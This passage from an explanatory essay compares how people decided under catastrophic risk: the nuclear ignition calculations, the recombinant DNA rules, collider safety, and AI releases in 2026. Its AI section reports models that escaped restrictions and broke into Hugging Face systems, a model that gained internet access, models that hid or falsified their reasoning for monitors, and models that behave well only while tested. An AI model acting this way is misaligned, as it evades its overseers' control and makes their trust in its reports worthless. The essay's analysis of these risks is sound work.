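With *c* = 0 this is 9%, as before. It rises to 19% when *c* = 1 and to 50% when *c* is just above 4. Suppose the members of a committee put the hazard anywhere between 1% and 50%, and no test can narrow their disagreement. If they learn that holding loses 5 units per demand, they should all favour deploying, even though their estimates of the hazard haven't changed. If they then learn that a cheap alternative would prevent the same losses, *c* returns to about 0 and they disagree again about whether to deploy.

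Evidence about how much damage a failure would do can have the same effect. A drill might show that staff can take over from the system within a minute, which would limit the damage. But neither kind of evidence helps much in the terminal variant, unless holding could end in a comparable disaster.

### Writing the decision down in advance

Before collecting evidence, a company can write down what it will do after each possible result. If it can't name a result that would change its decision, more tests are not worth paying for. The table gives a plan for the company that starts at 10%. It treats each finding separately and assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones.

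| Finding | Probability of the hazard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find the hazard | 100% | Hold until engineers remove it |
| They find 15 or more of 20 planted faults, but no hazard | 2.7% or less | Deploy |
| They find 2 to 14 planted faults, but no hazard | 3% to 9% | Plant more faults before deciding |
| They find at most one planted fault, and no hazard | 9.5% or more | Hold and improve the inspection |
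| After deployment at 2.7%, the first failure comes within 34,000 demands | Above 9% | Withdraw |
| After deployment at 2.7%, the first failure comes later | Below 9% | Keep deploying and investigate |

A failure multiplies the odds of the hazard by 100, no matter when it happens. In the last row, 34,000 successes have already made the hazard so improbable that a failure doesn't justify withdrawing the system. A system without the hazard also fails once in a million demands, so a company that promised to withdraw after any failure would eventually withdraw nearly every good system. In practice, investigating the cause would usually reveal more than the timing does, so the plan should also list the causes that would lead to withdrawal. In the terminal variant, the rows about failures after deployment are useless, and every finding that could lead to holding has to be available before deployment.

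The plan must also define a failure and specify who will judge whether one has occurred. Feynman describes how NASA loosened its rules for the shuttle's turbine blades. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the time to be certified. The American aviation authority, whose practice NASA seems to have adopted, counts a cracked blade as a failure. Inspectors then found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit instead of halving it, though the cracks could have formed at any time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds. Finally, it was argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

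Some changes to a plan are reasonable, because people learn things they could not have foreseen. Feynman grants that cracks may grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them in time. But a company that wants to relax a rule should have to give its reason in writing, apply the new rule to the old results, and get the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from deployment. It should do this before the next result arrives, because afterwards nobody can tell whether the company had its reason before it saw the result.

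## How have people decided in real cases?

Few people who faced a danger of this kind had written such a plan. Three of their decisions are old enough for their outcomes to be known: to set off the first nuclear explosion, to move genes between species, and to switch on large particle colliders. AI developers are now making a similar decision.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. The same might happen with the hydrogen in seawater.

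Only a nuclear explosion could heat air that much, so a full test meant setting off the explosion that people feared. The physicists had to rely on theory because there were no earlier explosions to learn from, and if the fear was justified, nobody would survive the first one.

Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, made the first calculations. In a 1991 interview, printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* by the science writer Horgan (2023), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought this finding soon convinced Teller and J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

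Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument more fully in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose it as radiation, and didn't estimate a probability. The radiation escapes because air is transparent. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out however it starts.

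Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that every reaction releases as much energy as the worst plausible one. Even so, the energy losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. But the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan reprints, notes that at the most dangerous temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, which the physicists found uncomfortably low.

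That temperature is about 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. Konopinski and colleagues estimated that heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of material. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In such a large ball of hot air, collisions between electrons and light would also remove more energy. The conclusion therefore didn't depend only on the factor of 1.6.

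The physicists in effect compared worst cases, but only among the possibilities that known physics allowed. With that restriction, maxmin can permit an action whose worst imaginable result is the end of the world. This worked because physics limited how bad the assumptions could be. The company in the running example has no such limit.

Bethe also noted that the elements in air and water are common in stars, at temperatures of around 20 million degrees, yet react there at least a hundred trillion times too slowly for an explosion. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of temperatures inside stars also come from theory. He insisted on a new study before anyone tested an improved bomb. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to repeat the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

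### Was the risk "three in a million"?

The best-known figure for this danger probably didn't come from the calculations. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Arthur Compton, to whom Oppenheimer had reported the danger in 1942. According to the passage, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

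The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe said that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." But shortly after the war, Time reported, he had told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

Both statements can be reasonable. If the physics is right, the air cannot burn. Any remaining risk is the chance that the physics or the calculation is wrong, and nobody had a good way to estimate that.

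Konopinski and colleagues acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Before an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what may happen so far into new territory. This objection cannot be refuted, but it applies to every experiment that goes beyond earlier ones.

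A more specific reason for doubt came in 1954, when American weapons designers tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They had assumed that the more common form of lithium in it would hardly react. It did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, spreading fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere had much larger margins and used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but experts in the same field had confidently left an important reaction out of their prediction for Castle Bravo.

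The way people made the decision is also open to criticism. The calculations were secret, so outsiders couldn't check them. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so holding back no longer risked Nazi rule.

### Moving genes between species

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Other biologists asked whether an escaped strain might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

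New methods soon made it easy to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, although nobody had seen either do any harm. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance that they didn't naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

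Testing could not settle the general worry, because every new combination of genes might have its own danger and a cancer might take decades to appear. Nobody could call back a bacterium once it had begun to spread. But unlike the bomb's designers, biologists could make a suspect organism in a sealed laboratory and see what it did to animals.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety measures that depended on the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory security and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. They also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria, of which no more than one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

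The guidelines presumed danger but allowed most research to continue under safety measures, which fits the idea that a precaution should be proportionate to the evidence for a threat. However, the ranking of dangers was largely guesswork. For example, DNA from primates required stricter measures than DNA from cold-blooded animals, on the theory that viruses hidden in primate DNA were more likely to infect people.

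### What justified relaxing the gene rules?

The NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from late 1978, and by 1980 most experiments with K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, needed only the lowest level of containment. No one was known to have fallen ill from the experiments, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

Four years of research could not have revealed a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. It was much more likely to reveal an infection that quickly made laboratory workers ill. But the workers used sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, and those precautions might explain the absence of illness. The NIH had to judge what would happen without the precautions, and the record didn't show that.

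Other evidence did bear on that question. K-12 descends from a sample taken in 1922 and has since adapted to life in the laboratory. When volunteers swallowed it in experiments published in 1975, it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic, because a bacterium needs many traits to spread and cause disease. That same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to produce a working protein in a bacterium.

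In the most direct test, Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin, working with the NIH, deliberately tried to cause harm. They reported in 1979 that they had put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli*. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies in their blood, so any infection would be easy to detect. Mice that ate the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected.

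The researchers also cut the viral DNA back out of the bacterial DNA and injected it alone, and it infected mice. This ruled out two other explanations for the earlier lack of infection: that the viral DNA was damaged, or that the test couldn't detect an infection. The step served the same purpose as planting a fault to check that a test can find it. In a companion study, they put two copies of the viral DNA end to end in a virus that infects bacteria. The modified virus could infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

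These results don't depend on how long laboratories had worked without an accident. They were much more informative about the feared mechanism than an accident-free record, because the researchers exposed the animals on purpose and knew what an infection would look like. But the experiments tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium. In 1979 Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks, and the experiments clearly had not. Extending the result to other genes required the more general knowledge about K-12.

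People have criticised the decisions from both sides. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it because he thought the scientists had raised an alarm without evidence. Others objected that the researchers were judging their own work, and that Asilomar left out biological weapons and most ethical questions. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded to this second criticism in 1976 by halting the riskier experiments at its universities and asking a panel of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

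### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared it would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Before the more powerful Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, the main fear was a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

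Physicists could not test this on a small scale, because the point of each collider was to reach conditions that no laboratory had produced. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been creating such conditions for more than four billion years by striking the Earth and the Moon. A 2008 safety review for CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced about a hundred thousand times as many collisions of comparable energy on Earth as the collider's whole programme would. In effect, the rule was that people may do what nature has done far more often without disaster.

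The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than the number of those collisions suggests. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision creates flies on at nearly the speed of light and may pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of what they create may move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

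Physicists expected, in theory, that such a small black hole would evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed this. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would follow if the theory were wrong and the black holes were stable.

Electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stay inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Neutral ones could escape from the Earth, but not from a white dwarf or a neutron star, the very dense remains of dead stars. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow in the Earth and in these stars. If it grew fast enough to destroy the Earth before the Sun burned out, black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars that astronomers know to be very old. If it grew more slowly, the Earth would be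 safe for billions of years.

Their argument relies on the absence of past disasters, but the survival of white dwarfs is far better evidence than the survival of the Earth. The argument also avoids observer selection, since the destruction of a distant white dwarf would not have killed the people on Earth who might have noticed it.

### How small must such a risk be?

In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how earlier reviews had used their numbers. One group had concluded, from how rarely stars explode, that the chance of a strangelet disaster at the first collider was at most one in 50 million. Kent multiplied that by six billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit in another review, which the collider's own laboratory had commissioned, allowed up to 60,000 expected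 deaths.

Multiplying Compton's three-in-a-million chance by the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 gives about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion per year. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter.

As with the rule of three, these figures are upper limits, so they don't show that the colliders were dangerous. Kent accepted that the second group relied mainly on theory. The criticism applies most strongly to those who thought the limit alone was reassuring enough.

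In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different objection, that the chance of a flaw in a safety argument may be far greater than the calculated risk. This is in line with the earlier formula for a mistaken safety argument. The collider debate supports them, because CERN's 2003 safety study relied on black holes evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano later had to examine what would happen if the black holes didn't evaporate.

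But a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider is seriously wrong. If the chance of disaster would then be 1 in a million, the overall risk is about 1 in a billion, or about seven expected deaths. If it would be 1 in 10, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between those figures, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on that choice.

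Ord and colleagues' point is a good reason to want several arguments that don't share a weak spot. Giddings and Mangano's analysis helps somewhat because it doesn't depend on black holes evaporating, but it still depends on astronomers being right about cosmic rays and old stars. Particle physicists, who had the most to gain from the experiments, also wrote most of the reviews. That doesn't make their calculations wrong, but it is a reason to ask people outside the field to look for mistakes.

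### Releasing AI models in 2026

AI companies worry that people will use very capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also fear that such a model will act against its developers' wishes, hide what it is doing and become impossible to control. Testing can't rule out this second danger, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), one researcher says that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Many existing safety methods would then stop working.

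OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote a rule in advance in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities into levels. The company may not deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and at the "Critical" level it must have such safeguards even during development. The framework gives no number for "sufficiently". An internal group advises on the safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

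Two events tested the framework in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models got around their restrictions during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's first pause in development for safety reasons.

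The pause shows that a rule written in advance can affect what a company does. But OpenAI was rewriting the rule at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Updating it was reasonable, since most of the old document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The new version still needed watching in case it was easier to satisfy, as happened with NASA's turbine blades.

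A second pause followed when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

### Reviews before each wider release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It then lets employees use the model for ordinary work, where safety depends less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour. Public release brings many more users, including some who want to do harm. Before each new stage, a review must assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if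 the evidence is too weak. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed summary.

This is staged deployment in which the company checks other evidence between stages, so it can stop without waiting for a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from earlier that year, when a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

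OpenAI considers this a success for gradual deployment, and it was, because the failures were found while few people were using the model. The failures also showed that the company's list of known failures was incomplete.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out an aspiration to have a full safety case before the company continues any major training run of this kind. The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability brings new complications. Flight software, by contrast, has a fixed specification that assessors can check it against.

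Anthropic drew a different conclusion from similar dangers. In August it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and that no pause on its most capable models was necessary as long as those safeguards worked. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the safeguards working. If they do, the company can tolerate some doubt about the model itself. But then it needs good evidence about the safeguards, and a lack of alarms is poor evidence if a capable model could avoid setting them off. Insiders told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

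Outside assessors could look for weaknesses that the company has missed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access appears to be much more restricted than the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The value of their approval will depend on whether their access was enough to find a serious problem.

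### Is it safer to keep a model inside the company?

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. These accounts are anonymous, and they describe worries rather than measured risks. But the employees have seen the models and the internal tests, so their doubts deserve more weight than those of outsiders who have not.

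One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the running example assumed that holding was harmless, and internal use may not be. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal model that OpenAI had no plans to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

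A company that worries about misuse can reduce the danger by not releasing a model. If it worries that the model will escape its control, it has to decide earlier, before giving the model access to tools or even before training it, because a review focused on public release would come too late.

### What carried the decisions?

| Case | Main reason for going ahead | Part played by the absence of failure |
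|---|---|---|
| First nuclear explosion | Calculations with pessimistic assumptions | Minor: the stars supported the theory |
| Relaxed rules on recombinant DNA | Knowledge of the bacteria, and deliberate tests on mice | Some, but the precautions may have explained it |
| Colliders | Theory, and the survival of old stars | Large, but the record was nature's |
| AI models in 2026 | Safeguards, monitoring and reviews | Small, because lesser failures had already occurred |

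The physicists could use laws that they had tested in other ways, and the biologists could create the feared conditions in a sealed room, so none of them had to rely mainly on a short record of the new technology working well. AI developers have no theory that excludes the feared behaviour and no long natural record of similar machines. A language model, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being tested.

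On the other hand, AI developers have far more warnings. OpenAI's models have broken out of their restrictions, whereas nobody in 1944 had seen even a small patch of air begin to burn. Anyone worried about losing control of a model would count such an incident as a near miss. It is stronger evidence of danger than anything the colliders' critics had, although we can't tell from it how likely a catastrophe is.

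The first three cases are only weak evidence that alarms of this kind are always false. The atmosphere didn't burn, no engineered bacterium caused an epidemic, and the Earth wasn't destroyed. But if each of the three decisions had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 73% chance that all three turned out well. Suppose someone began by thinking it equally likely that the decisions were all that risky or all completely safe. If survival counts as evidence at all, they should now lower the probability that the decisions were risky from 50% to 42%.

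Good outcomes also hide excessive caution. If the biologists had kept the 1974 moratorium permanently, there would still have been no epidemic, and people might have praised their caution. They would never have seen the medicines they had lost, such as the human insulin that modified bacteria were making for patients by 1982.

It is fairer to judge the decisions by whether the evidence could have come out badly, and whether anyone would have stopped if it had. The mice could have caught polyoma from the bacteria, and the NIH would then have had trouble relaxing its rules. Konopinski and colleagues could have found that fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, but their full report appeared only after the first test, so it could not have prevented that test. OpenAI has twice paused some of its work, for about two weeks each time. Those pauses are evidence that it can stop, but not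 that it would abandon a valuable model if the problem had no solution.
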